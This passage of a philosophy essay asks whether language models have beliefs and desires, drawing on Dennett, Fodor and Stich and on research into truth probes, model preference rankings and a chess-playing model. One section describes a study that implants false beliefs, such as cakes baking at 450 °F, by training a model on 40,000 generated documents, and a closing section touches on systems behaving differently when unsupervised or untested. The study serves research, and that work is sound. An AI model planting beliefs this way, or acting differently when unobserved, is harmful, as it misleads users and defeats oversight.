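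Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis", on which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with human beings. They ascribe attitudes holistically, as Davidson did. If we grant that ChatGPT answered a question, we have reason to grant that it understood the question, and then that it knows things and wants to help. Stich's Mrs. T is a reason for caution about these inferences, because she could answer a question about McKinley after losing nearly all the beliefs that usually accompany the answer. A system might likewise have some of the attitudes without being on a par with us.

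In "The Problem With Counterfeit People", which *The Atlantic* published in May 2023, eleven months before he died, Dennett warned that even experts find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance toward anything that seems to talk sensibly. He wanted making counterfeit people to be a crime, like making counterfeit money. His position is consistent with his theory, on which whether something has beliefs depends on how well the stance predicts its behavior, not on how naturally people adopt it. But the theory makes it hard to say why a counterfeit person would have no beliefs if the stance kept predicting its behavior reliably and in detail.

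### English as a language of thought

Fodor would have wanted to look inside the system, and one kind of AI system seems at first to fit his view well. A *language agent* is a program that surrounds a language model with files of English sentences that record what the agent has observed and is trying to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense, with English as their language of thought. Fodor's reasons for denying that people think in English concerned animals and small children, so they do not apply to a machine. If the agent's file contains "The tests failed because a file is missing", that sentence has content and helps cause what the agent does next.

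However, the mechanism in Fodor's account only had to compare the shapes of formulas. In a language agent, a whole language model has to read the sentence, so storing the sentence in a file does not explain how the agent understands it. In Dennett's terms, this account relies on a loan of intelligence until somebody explains what goes on in the model.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a representation inside a model must meet to count as belief-like. Roughly, it should be accurate on subjects the model knows about, be coherent, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model to produce its answers. Fodor required that a belief be true or false and have causal powers, and these conditions put his requirements in a form that researchers can check.

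Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, review the main theories of how an inner state gets its content, including causal theories of the kind Fodor favoured. They argue that language models meet key conditions of each theory, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have stable dispositions to act, which folk psychology also requires. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers proposes that researchers try to interpret the computational states of networks as beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes.

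A common way to look for beliefs in a language model is to list what beliefs do and then look for an inner state that does it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* criticizes this method and holds that researchers also need evidence from behaviour. Dennett had said much the same to Fodor and Lepore about finding the belief box.

### Reading truth from the activations

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, to the next. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total is high for sentences they know to be true and low for those they know to be false, then test the probe on new sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, did this at every layer of four small models,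 concentrating on one with 32 layers and 4,096 activations at each.

Each probe was scored by how often it ranked a true sentence above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every pair is ranked backwards. On sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But from the fourth layer to the tenth, the same probes scored about 0 on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Perhaps they were detecting whether a city and a country belong together, which matches truth only in sentences without "not". In the middle layers, probes trained on the simple sentences also sorted the negative ones correctly.

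Other failures persisted in later layers. A probe trained to judge claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation did badly on sums with two and worse on sums with three. The best weights also changed when Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a sentence was correct instead of just showing it the sentence.

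*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise found that probes trained on one task generally fail on others, though they transfer better between some pairs of tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that only some models have a consistent "truth direction", and that more capable models tend to have one. Probe failures in small models may therefore not carry over to the strongest models.

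A linear probe is a very short program. By Millhouse's criterion, a single set of weights that worked for every subject would be good evidence that a model really has the pattern we call believing something true. If each kind of sentence needs new weights, the translation gets longer and the evidence weaker. Even a perfect probe would not be enough to show belief, because researchers train it on which sentences are true, and a believer can be wrong. To find beliefs, they would need a probe that also detects what the model believes when it is mistaken. The probe would also have to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that the model uses the representation the probe finds. Poulis and colleagues did not examine this, since they did not compare their probes with the models' answers.

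### Cakes at 450 degrees

Ramsey, Stich and Garon held that folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity, on which a person can gain or lose a single belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give Llama 3.3 70B a false belief, using 24 false claims, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F and not 350 °F. They compared three methods:

- *Prompting*: put the claim into the model's instructions, with persuasive reasons.
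- *Direct editing*: change the connections that link a subject, such as the best temperature for cakes, with a particular answer.
- *Training on documents*: generate 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts from a world in which the claim is true, and train the model on them together with the same number of ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the claim affected the model's work on related tasks. They asked it to write the software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They also told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

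Direct editing did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a claim and leaving the rest unchanged. Prompted models applied the claims in related tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. Models trained on documents usually applied the claims in related tasks and maintained them when given arguments against them.

These results help with Congdon's villain. An instruction can change what a model says about cakes without changing what it says when someone presses it, so tests like these can separate a role from something more settled. They also fit Stich's view that we count a state as a certain belief partly because of the other states connected to it. A model that answers 450 degrees but then programs the oven for 350 is somewhat like Mrs. T.

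It is less clear what these results show about modularity. The successful method supplied several paragraphs of background for each claim, so it never implanted a single belief on its own. But a person who came to think that cakes bake at 450 degrees would also change her beliefs about ovens, which is consistent with folk psychology. Without the ordinary web pages and a special mark on the invented documents, the model tended to bring up its new "fact" when asked about unrelated things. This is harder to reconcile with folk psychology, since people can usually acquire a belief about cakes without bringing it up in unrelated conversations.

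Obviously false claims were harder to implant. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, the model used the cube law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. A strong realist might say that the model has two conflicting inner states, and that different questions bring out one or the other. Dennett would say that the intentional strategy gives no stable answer about what the model believes, and that there is nothing further to find. Tracing the two answers to separate parts of the network could show that the realist was right about this case.

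### Do the preferences form an order?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for desires in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They assumed that the value a model places on each outcome varies around an average, and calculated the averages that best fitted its choices.

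If a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, its preferences form a cycle and no ranking can fit them. Comparing three outcomes in pairs takes three questions, which can be answered in eight ways. Two of those form cycles, so a model answering at random would produce one a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles less than 1 per cent of the time in the largest models. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest calculated value over 60 per cent of the time.

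The values calculated for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found a similar ranking of nationalities when GPT-4o had to favour one side. When the researchers added a neutral answer to the scale, GPT-4o consistently chose it and valued all lives equally. The forced choice had produced a ranking, much as Dennett's waiter produces a preference about the number of baked beans by asking "How many?" The values could still be meaningful, because a model may someday face a choice with no neutral option.

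Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences affect anything besides the answers to such questions. They offered models outcomes the models had ranked highly in return for good work, to see whether the work changed. They concluded that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model or affects what it does elsewhere. By Dennett's standard, there is little reason to ascribe a desire that predicts only the answers to a questionnaire. Preferences between tasks may predict more. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty models to carry out the tasks they chose, and found that all of them had similar preferences, for example for explaining concepts and for troubleshooting.

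*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model whose choices are inconsistent may be mixing several consistent rankings. Suppose that a model ranks A above B above C a third of the time, B above C above A a third of the time, and C above A above B a third of the time. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. These overall preferences are circular, although each ranking is consistent. Smolin and Wilder, by contrast, needed only one hidden number to predict a model's answers about a case. So it may be easier to find a single set of beliefs for a model than a single set of desires, though the questions in the two experiments were very different.

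### Chess players trained on game records

The chess program that "wants" to get its queen out early now has a counterpart in a language model that nobody programmed to play chess. In 2024 Adam Karvonen trained a small language model to predict the next character in written records of real chess games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. He found that linear probes could read the position of the pieces from the model's activations. When he altered the activations to change the position they encoded, the model's moves tended to fit the altered board.

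The chess-playing model explicitly represents the things to which the rules of chess apply, as Fodor's 1987 view requires. Its activations encode which piece is on which square, although they don't look like sentences, and changing them changes its moves. An instrumentalist who expected nothing inside to correspond to "it thinks there is a knight on f6" would have been wrong about this model.

If the model often brought its queen out early, it might have no separate state responsible for that tendency, which would then be tacit, as it was in the program Dennett described. But Karvonen found that the model also estimates the players' skill, because strong and weak players are likely to continue a game differently. When he added the pattern of activity for high skill to the model's activations, it won up to 2.6 times as often. A general tendency to play well therefore depended on something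 a researcher could find and adjust, although the model contained no explicit instruction to play well.

Researchers could look for an early-queen habit in the same way, by comparing activations from games with and without an early queen, then adding the difference to the model's activations to see whether its openings change. If only the queen's behaviour changed, the habit would have its own inner cause, like the separate procedural rules that M. P. Smith thought Dennett had left out. If everything else changed too, Dennett's term "tacit" would describe the habit better.

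The skill experiment also raises a doubt about what the model wants. A player who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer assumes it is trying to win. Karvonen's model learned to continue games as their players would, so when it estimates that a player is weak, its best prediction may be a blunder. An opponent who expected the most reasonable move would then do worse than one who expected a weak player's typical mistake.

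### Conditions nobody has observed

Writers on the dangers of AI have objected that the intentional stance cannot support the predictions they most need, which are about what a system will do in circumstances unlike any so far, for instance once it can act without supervision. If saying that a system has a goal means only that ascribing the goal has predicted its behaviour up to now, we have no reason yet to expect the ascription to predict its behaviour in new circumstances.

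One reply is that we can test an ascription in circumstances other than those that suggested it. Smolin and Wilder fitted their method to two subjects and, for the best models, successfully predicted answers about a third. Zhou and Ackerman also tested an ascription in new circumstances, but found that the preferences they had measured did not act as incentives. So some ascriptions extend further than others, and we have to find out which. But if the circumstances that worry people most arise only when nobody is testing, no such experiment can include them.

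The rest of the reply has to come from an explanation of why the stance works. Dennett explained its success with animals by natural selection, which leads us to expect sensible behaviour in the surroundings to which a species is adapted. For a language model the explanation is training, which justifies confidence only in conditions that resemble the training. To be confident in other conditions, we would need to know what produces the behaviour. For instance, only someone who had looked inside the move-counter and the program that consults stored advice could say in advance which would keep its queen at home if the rules changed.
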